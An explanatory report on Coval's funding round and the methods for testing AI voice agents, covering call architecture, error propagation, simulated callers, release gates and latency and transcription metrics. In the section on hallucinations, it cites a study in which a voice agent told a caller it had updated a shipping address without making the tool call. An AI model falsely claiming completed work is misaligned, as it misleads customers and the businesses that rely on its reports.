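# Coval's $28 million funding round and the testing of AI voice agents

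## The funding round, the company and how a voice agent works

On 24 June 2026, the San Francisco company Coval announced that it had raised $28 million for its software, which tests AI voice agents. A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation, usually by phone, and can act for the caller, for example by looking up an account or moving an appointment. Before a business opens an agent to real customers, Coval's software calls the agent as simulated customers and scores those calls. It continues to score real calls after launch.

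Norwest, a venture capital firm, led the round, and Base10 Partners, Twilio Ventures and Y Combinator joined it. Twilio Ventures is the investment arm of Twilio, which sells the phone infrastructure that many voice agents run on, as The Next Web noted in *Coval raises $28M to stress-test AI voice agents*. The round was a Series A, which is usually a start-up's first large sale of new shares to venture firms. A Series A follows a smaller seed round, which pays for a first product, and investors at this stage generally expect the company to have customers and to seek more. In line with this, Coval plans to hire in sales and in solutions engineering (the staff who fit a product to each customer's systems), and to spend on deeper simulation, new integrations with other software, and better tools for human review and monitoring (Coval, 2026).

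### The company

Brooke Hopkins founded Coval in 2024. She had joined Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, in 2020, according to Norwest's *She Helped Prove Self-Driving Cars Could Work* (2026), and led the team behind its evaluation infrastructure: the storage, scheduling and developer tools that engineers used to run millions of simulations. Hopkins says in Y Combinator's company profile, *Coval*, that she wrote the first versions of the dataset storage herself. Coval says its product applies the same evaluation method to conversations.

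Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives young companies money and a few months of coaching in return for a stake, took Coval into its Summer 2024 batch. The product launched publicly that October. MaC Venture Capital led a $3.3 million seed round, with General Catalyst and Y Combinator among the other investors, as McKay reported in *AI Testing Platform Coval Raises $3.3M to Scale Agent Evaluation Tech*. Startup Intros (2025), a database of funding rounds, dates the announcement to 23 January 2025. Coval says it has raised $31 million in total, including the Series A.

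By then Coval had over 60 customers, including Zoom, the video-calling company, and Deepgram, which sells speech technology to builders of voice agents. Norwest also lists Perplexity, the AI search company, as a customer.

Little has changed since June. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Coval in the deal, confirmed the terms on 10 July. In late August, AI Engineer's *Coval*, a profile on a conference site, still listed total funding of $31 million. It also describes a sideline in which Coval publishes benchmarks of companies that sell speech models and makes the code and input data public. Plushcap (2026), a site that summarises company blogs, reports that in September Hopkins and Tianshu Cheng of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, discussed when a voice team should stop renting models and host its own.

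### One request, step by step

The standard design for a voice agent is a cascade, a chain of separate models for speech-to-text, language and text-to-speech. OpenAI's guide to testing voice agents uses a restaurant booking as its running example. A caller asks for a table for two at seven in the evening, in the name of Maya, "on August 7—sorry, August 6".

The agent receives sound as a continuous stream, so software has to detect when the caller has finished speaking. *Voice agent architecture* (Hall, 2026), a guide from the voice-software company LiveKit, describes several ways to do this. The one that takes the least computing is voice activity detection, in which a small model checks whether the stream contains speech, and a long enough silence counts as the end of the turn. This method ignores the meaning of the words, so it can't distinguish a pause for thought from the end of a turn.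 Some speech-to-text services send a signal when the words so far seem complete. Hall considers it better still to use a language model or a small classifier that reads the transcript as it grows and estimates whether the sentence is over. This method can handle a caller who hesitates between "I want to book a flight to" and the name of the city.

Meanwhile, speech-to-text turns the audio into written words, and in a streaming system it sends out partial transcripts while the caller is still talking. The language model receives the transcript, the conversation so far and standing instructions from the business. It can't access the reservation book directly, so it produces a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. The correct tool call here names the function create_reservation and fills in four fields: the guest name Maya, the date 2026-08-06, the time 19:00 and a party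 of two. The restaurant's software runs the function, stores the booking and returns a result. The language model uses that result to write a reply, and text-to-speech turns the reply into sound. OpenAI counts the conversation as a success only if exactly one reservation exists, for August 6, and the agent waited until the tool had succeeded to confirm it.

If each stage waits for the one before it to finish, Hall estimates a delay of two to four seconds, which is long on the phone. Production systems therefore overlap the stages, so that text-to-speech starts on the first words of a reply while the language model is still writing the rest. Hall's targets are under 50 milliseconds to carry the audio, 100 to 200 for the first piece of transcript, 200 to 400 for the language model's first output and 100 to 300 for the first sound of the reply. The upper ends add up to 950 milliseconds, just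 under the one second he treats as natural. But these targets leave out the tool call and the silence needed for turn detection, so a turn with a slow database lookup could easily take longer than a second. Agents can fill the gap with a phrase such as "I'm checking". In *Voice agents*, OpenAI advises developers to time those phrases separately from the answer the caller needs.

A single speech-to-speech model takes in audio, produces audio and issues tool calls along the way. OpenAI's Realtime API and Google's Gemini Live work like this. Hall says the delay can be under 500 milliseconds and rates the rhythm and tone of the speech as more natural, because the model works on sound directly. Developers have less control than in a cascade, where they can read the intermediate text, run a policy check on a reply before anyone hears it, or replace a weak speech-to-text model without changing the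 rest. OpenAI still recommends this chained design to developers who want that control. A cascade also leaves a written record between its stages, which often shows testers where a call went wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-Live divides the work differently. One model listens and speaks at the same time and hands reasoning and tool calls to a second model in the background, so the caller can keep talking while the booking goes through. This handoff adds another point where a request can be distorted.

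### How an error travels

A fault can occur at each step of Maya's call. If turn detection treats the short pause after "August 7" as the end of the request, the language model starts work on the wrong date and Maya's correction arrives as an interruption, perhaps after the booking has gone through. If speech-to-text transcribes "Maya" as "Mia", the tool call is still well formed and the table is booked, but the agent finds nothing under Maya's name when she calls the next day to cancel. Even with a perfect transcript, the language model can keep the first date, or book a table for someone who only asked whether one was free; OpenAI lists both as typical failures. If the reservation system responds slowly and the agent sends the request twice, Maya ends up with two tables. If text-to-speech garbles the date in the confirmation, she will "correct" a booking that was right, and the agent will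 process that correction as the next turn's input.

Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured how much transcription errors affect the tool call. (ASR, automatic speech recognition, is another name for speech-to-text.) They gave a language model 594 spoken requests, each with one known correct action, first as the exact words and then as transcripts from three speech-to-text systems. The model chose the correct action 82.3% of the time with the exact words and 71.9% to 74.9% of the time with the machine transcripts, which had between six and eight wrong words per hundred.

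The effect of a wrong word depends heavily on which word it is. Wang and colleagues made one small edit at a time to 210 of the requests. In "Set the temperature to 22", replacing "the" with "a" leaves the tool call unchanged, but replacing "22" with "32" sends a different number to the thermostat. Across all 210 requests, edits to negations such as "not" lowered accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, edits to numbers by 21.9 and edits to small grammatical words by 2.9. The test used a small language model and synthetic voices, so the exact figures would change with a different set-up, but the ranking held when they repeated it with a second small model.

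A stronger language model does not seem to be better at recovering what a caller meant from a faulty transcript. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) compared several language models on spoken questions in noise and found that transcription errors lowered their scores by similar amounts, although some models scored much higher than others to begin with. Adding a disclaimer to the prompt had almost no effect on three of the four models and lowered the fourth's score by about three points. These results are unsurprising, because a model cannot tell from the sentence "Set the temperature to 32" that the caller said 22.

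*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found the same weakness in real call logs. In telecom and retail calls, recognition errors fell mainly on names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, which a business needs to look up a customer. Agents often asked again for a phone number that the caller had already given in the requested format, and more of these callers ended up with a human. In some calls, spelling out the name did not help either.

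A model that works directly from the sound avoids only some of these problems. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example in which speech-to-text rendered "Heat down" as "Feet down". A model with direct access to the audio could often recover the meaning in such cases, though in another example it returned rock music where the cascade had correctly returned rap. In *τ-Voice* (2026), Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues tested speech-to-speech agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on simulated customer-service calls. Two raters then reviewed 91 failures, drawn from tasks that had become harder when the test moved from text to speech or from a quiet line to a noisy one, so the sample leans towards trouble with sound. Of the 77 failures that the raters blamed on the agent, 26 were transcription errors and 29 were errors of logic. Authentication was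 the worst bottleneck, because the agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, and no later step could go ahead without a verified customer.

Another 12 of those failures were hallucinations, meaning that the agent made something up. In one call the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having made a tool call. Neither the caller nor anyone who reads only the transcript can tell that the update never happened. The missing change shows up in the trace (the record of what the agent's components did during the call) and in the customer database.

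Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If each turn has five steps and each step goes right 99 times in 100, a ten-turn call has fifty steps and will be free of faults about 61 times in 100, assuming that the faults are independent. That figure overstates the harm, because many faults are as minor as "a" for "the" and callers catch others. But it shows why an agent can perform poorly on whole calls even when all its parts test well.

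### Why the same call can go differently twice

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, usually picking each at random from the likely candidates. On one run the agent might ask Maya to confirm August 6 at seven, and she says yes. On another it might start with "Let me see what we have", and she waits in silence. From then on, the two conversations have different transcripts, timing and chances to go wrong.

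Developers can reduce this randomness but not quite eliminate it. Wang and colleagues set it to zero and still ran 50 of their requests three times each to check for remaining variation. Ray and colleagues tested every agent with the same preset schedule of background noise and lost audio, but the language models at both ends of the call still varied from run to run. Norwest points out that an update to the underlying language model can also break a call flow that worked the week before. A single good call is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be good, and OpenAI tells developers to run representative scenarios several times.

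### What Coval sells

Coval's product has three parts: simulation, production monitoring and human labelling. In a simulation, an AI system plays a customer with a goal and talks to the agent under test for up to 15 minutes. Coval then scores the conversation on metrics its client has chosen. For production monitoring, the client sends Coval transcripts of real calls, with or without the audio. Coval scores them on the same kinds of metric, sends alerts when something looks wrong and lets the client turn a failed call into a new test. For human labelling, people read or listen to calls and enter their own verdicts. Coval shows how closely the automatic scores match these verdicts, so that the client can rewrite a metric that repeatedly gives wrong results.

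## How a simulated call is built and run

A simulated call is a live spoken conversation between the agent being tested and a simulated caller, which works much like a voice agent. Coval's caller uses speech-to-text to transcribe the agent's speech, a language model to compose replies and text-to-speech to speak them. The simulator in Pipecat, an open-source framework for building voice agents, copies the caller's description and goal word for word into the language model's instructions and adds an instruction to stay in character.

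Suppose a clinic has an agent that reschedules appointments. Its programmers could write a unit test, which runs one piece of a program on a fixed input and compares the output with the right answer. Such a test could confirm that the booking function rejects a date in the past, but it would not show whether the agent asks the patient for a date. Strands Agents' *Simulators*, a guide from a toolkit for building AI agents, likewise objects that checks on single inputs and outputs miss whatever depends on earlier turns.

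Replaying a recording of a patient tests how well the agent handles speech, but the recording can't answer questions that weren't part of the original call. A staff member who phones in can answer any question and may notice faults nobody thought to look for, but can't make hundreds of calls after every change or play the same patient identically each time. A simulated caller can adapt to the agent and make calls in bulk. However, the clinic then has to trust a second language model, which also makes mistakes.

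### Connecting the agent

A client starts by giving Coval a way to reach the agent. For an agent that answers calls, this is a phone number or a SIP address. SIP (Session Initiation Protocol) is the standard that internet phone systems use to set up calls.

The choice affects the sound quality. Ordinary phone lines carry narrowband audio, with 8,000 samples a second (8 kHz), which can only represent frequencies below 4 kHz. Much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f" is above that, which is one reason people spell out their names on the phone. With a SIP address, the client can switch to 16 kHz if the agent supports it. Coval doesn't offer the switch for ordinary numbers, because the carrier's part of the call would stay narrowband whatever Coval sent. If the clinic's patients call an ordinary number, the clinic should test at 8 kHz too, because otherwise the agent will receive clearer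 speech in the test than in real calls.

The connection also determines how easily the clinic can recognise a test call. Coval attaches an identifying label to each call it places. The label survives on a direct SIP connection, but phone carriers strip it out, so a clinic with an ordinary number has to identify test calls by the calling number or the time of the call. If a simulated patient moves an appointment in the live diary, the real appointment changes, so the clinic needs a test diary or some way to send test calls to one.

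Coval can also connect over the internet instead of the phone network, for example through LiveKit or Pipecat's hosting service. This is convenient for developers, but it leaves out any damage the phone line does to the sound.

An outbound agent, such as one that rings patients with reminders, has to place the call itself. Coval sends the client's system a web request containing a simulated customer's phone number. The system has 30 seconds to respond. Its agent then dials the number, and the simulated customer picks up. The test therefore covers the client's dialling software as well as the conversation.

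### Test cases and personas

A test case defines what the caller wants, and a persona defines how the caller behaves. One of the clinic's test cases might read: "You have an appointment on Tuesday at ten. Ask to move it to Thursday afternoon. Your date of birth is 4 March 1980, but give it only if the agent asks." The clinic also lists what it expects the agent to do, such as ask for the date of birth, offer a time on Thursday afternoon and repeat the new time. Coval can report the share of these expectations that the agent met, so meeting two out of three would score 0.67. A test case can also store facts for a metric to look up, such as the correct new day, so the clinic can write one metric for all its cases.

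Coval's *The Three-Layer Testing Framework for Voice AI* (2026) suggests 50 test cases for a regression set, which checks that what worked before still works. Fifteen cover the most common reasons for calling, ten cover transactions and ten cover requests for information. Five each cover identity checks, transfers to a person and recovery from misunderstandings. Coval recommends a second set of deliberately awkward calls, such as one where the caller makes three requests in one sentence, and a third set built up from failures in real calls. In its example of such a failure, an agent handles "change my address" correctly but misroutes callers who say "update my address". The team turns that wording into a test case, confirms that the current agent fails it, fixes the agent and runs the case again. The number 50 is a rule of thumb from a company that sells testing, and Coval gives no evidence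 that 50 cases catch more than 30 would.

Coval's personas have settings for voice, accent, who speaks first, and background noise, such as a café or a crying baby. A persona can also stay silent for the whole call, which shows how the agent handles a patient who has put the phone down. An impatient persona interrupts on a timer, roughly every 90, 45 or 30 seconds, regardless of what the agent is saying. An angry persona expresses anger mostly through angry words and short sentences, because Coval can't directly control the emotion in its voice. These settings can show whether the agent recovers from an interruption or a sharp remark, but not how closely the personas match real patients.

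Coval advises clients to keep the persona and the test case separate. If the clinic writes "you are a rude patient who wants to move an appointment" into a test case, it can't run the same request with a polite patient, and it can't tell whether the rudeness or the request caused a failure.

### Improvised and fixed callers

By default, the simulated caller receives a description of the scenario and improvises its replies to the agent. One test case can therefore cover many versions of a conversation, and the caller can handle questions the test's author did not foresee. The drawback is that the caller's wording, like the agent's, varies from run to run.

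Coval offers two ways to fix in advance what the caller says. With a script, the caller speaks an ordered list of exact lines, one per turn, in the persona's voice and with its background noise. With uploaded audio, Coval plays a recording of the caller, then waits 30 seconds for the agent to finish and ends the call. The recording also lets the clinic check the agent's transcript against exactly what the caller said. A client can also supply a transcript of an earlier conversation, which the caller follows as closely as it can.

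A scripted caller makes it easier to compare two versions of an agent, but only while the conversation stays on the expected path. Suppose the clinic's script runs "I'd like to move my appointment", then "Thursday afternoon", then "Yes, that's fine". If a new version of the agent sensibly asks for the date of birth first, the scripted patient replies "Thursday afternoon", and the call fails although the agent did nothing wrong. Coval's detector can end a scripted call early when the agent strays too far from the expected flow, and it records that as the reason. The clinic then has to work out whether the agent got worse or the script is out of date.

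Recordings also cause timing problems. Coval plays the file exactly as recorded, so the pauses between the patient's sentences presumably stay the same length however long the agent talks, and the patient may talk over a slower agent. X-Talk, a toolkit for spoken dialogue systems, fixes the timing by cutting the caller's side into clips and timing each from an event in the conversation, for example 2.5 seconds after the agent's reply ends. The recorded answer may still not match the agent's question.

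A business can use both kinds of call. An improvised call is better for finding a fault, and a fixed one is better for checking later that the fault has not come back. Google Cloud's testing tool supports this sequence by letting a developer save a simulated conversation as a "golden" test, with fixed user inputs and expected replies.

### Launching the clinic's test

The client next chooses metrics, such as response delay or whether the agent behaved as expected. It then sets how many times to repeat each test case and how many calls to run at once, and launches the run. Coval suggests starting with one to three repeats and one or two calls at a time.

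Even a test with one scenario can find faults. *How to Automate Voice AI Agent Testing & Evaluation with Coval* describes a trial by WebRTC.ventures, which builds voice and video software. The company connected a customer-support agent by phone, chose a persona and wrote a scenario in which a customer can't get into an account after changing the password. The agent collected the details it needed, but it interrupted the customer at least once, took about two seconds on average to respond, and spoke symbols such as "#" and "*" aloud, probably because its language model was formatting text for a screen. The agent was running on a developer's machine, which WebRTC.ventures gives as one possible cause of the delay, so response times may differ in live service. The spoken symbols would probably persist, and a developer who checked only whether the agent had completed the task would have missed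 them.

For broader coverage, the clinic writes 40 test cases and uses the seven personas in Coval's guide to audio-quality testing: a Standard Customer as the baseline, and callers who are impatient, are confused, interrupt, speak very fast, have loud background noise or have a quiet voice. Running each combination three times takes 40 × 7 × 3 = 840 calls. If calls average four minutes, the test produces 56 hours of audio and takes 2.8 hours with 20 calls in parallel.

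The average call length is a guess, and a few stuck calls can raise it, because Coval by default lets a call run for ten minutes before cutting it off. The number of calls that can run at once matters even more. Coval's more natural voices support only about 12 simultaneous connections, so the test would take 4 hours and 40 minutes with them. Coval's add-on for GitHub, where many programmers store and review code, accepts at most five parallel calls per run. If only five calls ran at once, the same test would take over 11 hours.

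Every persona should get the same test cases. Suppose that 30 of the clinic's 40 cases are simple moves, which the agent gets right 95% of the time, and that the other 10 also involve a change of doctor, which it gets right half the time. To save money, the clinic draws ten cases at random for each persona. If the Standard Customer gets ten simple moves, the agent will score 95% on average. If the persona with background noise gets five of each kind, the agent will average 72.5%. The clinic would conclude that noise lowers the agent's score by 22.5 percentage points, when in this example noise has no effect. The clinic can still save money by drawing ten cases if it gives every persona the same ten, as Coval also advises. It can then compare the personas case by case and listen to the calls that went well without noise and badly with it.

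Coval groups all seven personas under audio quality, but the impatient and confused customers also use different words, even when the test cases are identical. A low score for the confused customer might come from how the agent handles vague answers rather than the sound. To test the effect of noise alone, the clinic could copy the Standard Customer and change only the background.

Coval also warns against reading only the table of scores. A judge may return UNKNOWN when a call ended early or the transcript contains too little to judge, and Coval treats such results as a reason to listen to the recording. If the clinic left them out, the agent's results with the noisiest persona could look better than they were, because the worst calls would have no score.

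### Comparing versions and blocking a release

The clinic can use its test set to choose between versions of its agent. It creates a variant, which Coval calls a mutation, by overriding one or more settings, and Coval tests the original and every variant on the same cases in one run. Two variants would raise the clinic's 840 calls to 2,520. For a phone agent, Coval can vary only the labels sent with a SIP call. The clinic's own system has to read the label and load the matching prompt or model. On an ordinary phone line, the carrier would remove the label before the clinic's system could read it.

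Coval can also repeat a test every hour, day or week and send an alert when a chosen metric falls below a threshold. This is useful even when the clinic has changed nothing, because a supplier might have changed one of the models the clinic uses.

A stricter use is a release gate, an automatic check that stops a new version from going live if it fails its tests. Coval recommends running the whole regression set at every release and stopping deployment if "a known scenario breaks." Its GitHub add-on can start a test whenever a programmer proposes a code change.

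However, Coval's documented settings for the add-on do not include a pass mark. The add-on returns an identifier for the run, a link to the results and a status. The status COMPLETED means only that Coval finished the simulations, so a run can be complete even if the agent failed with every patient. Coval's sample code posts a tick and a link to the results. To block a release, the clinic would have to add a step that fetches the scores and compares them with a threshold. Anthropic's teaching material on automated tests gives an invented example of a check that blocks a change. A customer's name and phone number end up in a log, so one of five checks fails and the proposed change fails too.

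The full set of 840 calls is too slow to run on every change. Cekura, a rival of Coval, recommends using a selected part of the regression set for a gate. If the clinic runs ten important cases three times each with one persona, the 30 calls take 24 minutes at five in parallel. That is still longer than the add-on's default waiting time of ten minutes, so the clinic would have to raise the limit.

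It must also decide how many failures to allow. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds in 99% of calls will complete 30 calls without a failure only about 74% of the time (0.99 to the power of 30). A gate that requires a perfect score would block this good agent about one time in four, and programmers would soon learn to ignore the gate or rerun the tests until they passed. Requiring 28 successes out of 30 lets the same agent through more than 99% of the time and still blocks a version that fails one case on all three attempts. But an agent that has slipped to 90% on every case would pass about 41% of the time. Because a small gate can easily miss a gradual decline like this, even though it is good at catching a broken feature, there is reason to run the full set overnight as well.

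### When the simulated caller makes the mistake

A simulated patient can hide a fault in the agent if it doesn't follow its instructions, which the clinic has so far assumed it will. For example, a patient told to give a date of birth only if the agent asks might open with "Hello, I was born on 4 March 1980 and I'd like to move my appointment." If the agent has a serious fault and never asks callers to identify themselves, this call won't reveal it, because the agent already has the date of birth, moves the appointment and passes a check on the outcome. In real use, the agent would move appointments for anyone who rang up.

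The same mistake can also lower a good agent's score. A well-built agent has no reason to ask for a date of birth it has just heard, so a judge with the instruction "the agent should ask for the date of birth" marks it down.

A simulated caller that forgets its goal causes a different error. Suppose the caller plays a patient who is supposed to insist on Thursday, but accepts when the agent offers Wednesday. The agent books Wednesday, and the test fails because it checks the diary for a Thursday appointment. A developer may then spend the afternoon changing a prompt that worked.

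If the simulated callers made errors in 5% of the clinic's 840 calls, 42 calls would be affected. If all 42 counted as failures, an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time would score 85.5%. The errors may also be spread unevenly across personas. A persona instructed to act confused seems more likely to lose track of its goal, and the clinic could then mistake the caller's errors for the agent's.

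A client can tell the simulated caller to wait for a particular phrase before speaking, but Coval warns that this is "not 100% deterministic" and suggests running the test several times when timing is critical. The caller can also mishear the agent, since it relies on its own speech-to-text. Even with interruptions switched off, it may start talking before the agent has finished because it mistakes a short pause for the end of the agent's turn. Coval describes this overlap as realistic, but it is a nuisance for a clinic that wants to test its agent without interruptions.

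Research on simulated people suggests that a simulated caller can hold a smooth conversation without following its instructions. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning* had language models play a patient, a student and a chat partner, and checked, among other things, whether each line fitted the description in the prompt. According to Ellmo's summary of the study, one small model in open conversation scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with its own earlier lines, but only 0.619 for agreement with its description. Further training that rewarded consistency reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. A model has more opportunity to depart from its description in open conversation than in a four-minute call about an appointment, and larger models may do better, so the clinic shouldn't expect errors on this scale. But the gap between the two scores shows why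 a reviewer has to compare the caller's lines with the test case, since a patient who wrongly accepts Wednesday can still sound natural.

The clinic can automate much of that comparison. *Models are Worse at Persona-Following than You Think* scores simulated shoppers in conversations with an AI salesperson, and one of its most important criteria is whether the shopper kept to the intended goal. Most of its criteria allow only a 0 or a 1, because language models are unreliable at using finer scales. Coval lets a client restrict a judge to the caller's lines, which is enough for a question like "Did the user request Thursday afternoon?" The judge needs both sides of the conversation to tell whether the patient gave the date of birth too early, because that depends on what the agent had already asked. When a test depends on a single detail, a script is safer because the caller can't volunteer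 anything.

After finding a faulty call, the clinic can discard it or run it again. Among voice-agent benchmarks, EVA-Bench regenerated 12.0% of its trials, and VAmoS Energy removed 305 calls. Coval has a button for repeating individual calls, but the new call overwrites the old recording, transcript and scores. A client who wants to keep them as evidence of what went wrong has to launch a new run. The clinic would do well to listen to a call before discarding it, because a confusing question from the agent may have caused the caller's error.

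A developer has a reason to look for caller errors after a failed call but not after a pass, which can inflate the score. If an agent succeeds in 80% of calls and the clinic repeats every failed call once, the score rises to 96% with no improvement in the agent. The clinic should therefore apply the caller check to all 840 calls, including the passes, and repeat a call only when the caller broke its instructions.

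## Measuring sound, timing and transcription

Once the clinic has a set of valid calls, it can take many measurements from the recordings and traces without using a language model to judge them. Coval warns that a call can pass every yes-or-no test of the task even though the recording is plainly broken. Two of the three metrics that Coval recommends to beginners, response delay and interruptions, come from the audio.

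### Response delay

Coval measures response delay by running voice activity detection on the recording and counting the milliseconds from when the caller stops speaking to when the agent starts. Coval's *Built-in Metrics* gives a target of under 500 milliseconds for real-time conversation and under two seconds for complex queries.

Few current agents seem to meet the first target. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents that negotiate freight prices. A program played each agent a haulier's recorded lines and timed the replies. The median wait was 2.6 seconds for a cascade built with Pipecat, 3.1 for one built with LiveKit and 2.4 for OpenAI's GPT-Live. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 systems and found average delays of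 about one to five seconds on turns without a tool call, and longer delays on turns with one. *EVA-Bench* counts a reply as late only from 2.75 seconds, or from four seconds if the agent made a tool call. If the clinic set an alert at 500 milliseconds, it would go off on nearly every call.

Coval's target is closer to the timing of human conversation, where the most common gap between speakers is under 200 milliseconds. People may tolerate longer gaps from a machine. In an experiment reported in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the agent that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 most disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. Longer delays also reduced trust. The shortest delay tested was 1.5 seconds, so the experiment can't show whether people would have preferred a delay of half a second.

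The measured delay also depends on whether timing stops at a filler phrase such as "let me check" or at the answer. Popoca Moran and colleagues timed both. GPT-Live made its first sound 471 milliseconds sooner than the Pipecat agent, but they found no clear difference in when the answer began.

An average can hide the waits that callers notice most. If 19 replies take 0.8 seconds each and the twentieth takes six seconds, the average is still only 1.06 seconds. *Benchmarking STT for Voice Agents*, by Daily, which sells real-time voice and video infrastructure, therefore recommends also looking at the 95th percentile, the time that only one response in 20 exceeds. The 95th percentile was over 4.5 seconds for all three freight agents.

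### Interruptions and silences

Coval counts an interruption whenever the agent starts to speak before the caller has finished, and reports the number per minute. Two interruptions in a four-minute call give a rate of 0.5. Coval sets no limit for an acceptable rate.

The clinic should read this figure together with the delay, because an agent that waits less before replying will usually cut off more callers. *TurnBench* (2026) compares programs that detect the end of a turn. A crude detector based on loudness typically reacted 117 milliseconds before the turn ended, but had a false-positive rate between 0.51 and 0.70. Google's Gemini had a false-positive rate of 0.03 or less, but typically took 1.2 seconds and missed about a third of the endings. People did better than either program, typically beginning 151 milliseconds before the other speaker finished, presumably because they could tell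 what was coming.

Coval's interruption rate leaves out cases where the caller talks over the agent. Listeners often say "uh-huh" or "ok" only to show that they are following. Popoca Moran and colleagues played such sounds while their agents were speaking. With default settings, the Pipecat agent stopped 26 times out of 28 and the LiveKit agent 21 times out of 22. In one call, a haulier had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent had just begun to say that it could raise its offer to sixteen thousand and something when the haulier's "ok" led it to register a deal at 16,500. This kind of error occurred in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls.

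Coval records a failure to respond when at least three seconds of silence separate two turns by the caller and the agent says nothing in between. It treats even one occurrence as a critical failure. A related measure counts only the cases in which the agent answers after the caller has spoken again. The documentation is inconsistent about the limit, as it also refers to a "5-second default" in a note beside the three-second rule. A clinic that needs a definite limit can set its own in the custom version of the metric.

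This definition can also produce false alarms. A patient might say "My insurance number is", spend four seconds looking for the card and then read out the number. That could register as two turns with a silence between them, although the agent was right to wait. The definition does not seem to cover a more serious failure, in which the agent goes silent and the patient hangs up without another word, because there is no second turn.

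### Noise and speech faults

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with the power of the background noise when nobody is talking. It is measured in decibels, a logarithmic unit. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 10 decibels it has ten times. Coval rates a ratio above 20 as excellent and 10 to 20 as acceptable for most uses, and warns that a ratio below 10 may make speech hard to recognise.

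Other measures detect specific faults in the agent's voice. A dropout is a gap of 50 to 200 milliseconds in which the sound falls at least 25 decibels below the surrounding audio. The fall has to be abrupt, so that natural pauses don't count. Coval considers fewer than one dropout every two minutes mostly harmless, and says more than one or two a minute make the audio noticeably choppy. A loop occurs when text-to-speech gets stuck and repeats a piece of audio. Coval counts a loop if the piece lasts at least a second and plays at least three times with almost identical pitch. The pitch test is meant to exclude cases where the agent deliberately says the same thing again.

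An agent's voice can also drift until it sounds like a different person. To detect this, Coval uses a model that converts short stretches of speech into lists of numbers that represent the speaker's voice. It compares each stretch with the first 15 seconds of the call and with a moving 30-second window, and measures the difference as a distance from 0 to 1. A distance below 0.2 is normal, and most listeners can hear a change above 0.3 to 0.4.

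Coval combines eight such checks into a single score, where 1 is clean and anything from 0.8 up is "Good". Because the score is a weighted average, it can hide a serious fault. If the eight weights were equal, a call with the worst possible looping and no other fault would still score 0.875. The clinic should set separate alerts for the faults it cares about.

Coval gives contradictory advice on one measure, the share of pitched sound above 300 hertz. In its list of metrics, Coval describes this share as a sign of a natural voice and rates anything over 40% as "very natural". But in its guide to audio-quality testing, it advises clients against using the share as a score for perceived quality, because it only measures how pitch is distributed. The guide's advice seems safer, since a naturally deep voice could score badly.

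### Finding the cause of a delay

The recording shows how long the patient waited, and the trace can show why. A trace consists of spans, each of which records when one operation started and ended. The clinic's developers have to set up the agent to send spans to Coval, although Coval offers a tool that does this for agents built with some common frameworks. Coval draws the spans as bars on a timeline and computes how long speech-to-text, the language model and text-to-speech each took to produce its first output.

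The following breakdown is invented but uses plausible figures. A patient has asked for Thursday afternoon, and the agent must check the diary before replying.

| Stage | Starts (ms) | Ends (ms) | Added to the wait (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deciding that the patient has finished | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Speech-to-text completes the transcript | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Language model produces a tool call | 500 | 950 | 450 |
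| Diary returns the free times | 950 | 1,650 | 700 |
| Language model starts its reply | 1,650 | 2,050 | 400 |
| Text-to-speech produces the first sound | 2,050 | 2,250 | 200 |
| Sound travels to the patient | 2,250 | 2,400 | 150 |

The patient waits 2.4 seconds. Speech-to-text adds nothing to the wait, because it finishes before the agent has detected the end of the patient's turn. Buying a faster speech-to-text model would therefore waste money, but halving the diary lookup time would save 350 milliseconds. The stages' lengths add up to 2.65 seconds, which is more than the actual wait.

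Popoca Moran and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their two cascades, speech-to-text finished before the end-of-turn detector in at least 99% of replies. A tool call added about a second in all three agents, more than any difference between the agents. In the LiveKit agent, the detector wrongly classified the haulier's turn as unfinished in 31% of replies and waited 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 0.6. A developer who looked only at the three model times would not find the cause of this delay.

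The agent's own timings also leave out part of the wait, because they start when the agent detects the silence and stop when it sends its first sound. Pipecat's own figure was 9% below what the listener experienced, and LiveKit's was 22% below. By their own figures the two were almost equally fast, but the listener waited 474 milliseconds longer for LiveKit. Most of that gap came from the test set-up, in which LiveKit's audio travelled through a cloud server while the Pipecat agent ran on the same computer as the test program. For GPT-Live, OpenAI advertises a delay of about 0.8 seconds, which matches the model's internal timestamps, but the listener waited 2.4 seconds. With a speech-to-speech model, the clinic would also see only the tool calls in the trace, not how the rest of the delay divides up.

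### Word error rate

The standard measure of transcription is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words that speech-to-text replaced with another word, D is the number it left out, and I is the number it added. N is the number of words in the reference transcript. Coval calls a rate below 0.10 excellent and a rate from 0.10 to 0.30 acceptable for most agents. It says a higher rate may seriously affect understanding.

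Suppose a patient says, "Hello, I would like to move my appointment to Thursday afternoon, please, and my booking code for it is BK7D2." The agent's speech-to-text gets everything right except the code, which it writes as BK7T2. If the code counts as one word, one of the 20 words was replaced, so the word error rate is 1/20 = 0.05. This is excellent on Coval's scale, but the agent can't find the booking.

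A second transcript reads, "I would like to move appointment Thursday afternoon and my booking code for it is BK7D2." It leaves out four words, so its rate is 4/20 = 0.20, four times as high as the first transcript's. But the agent still finds the booking and identifies the request correctly.

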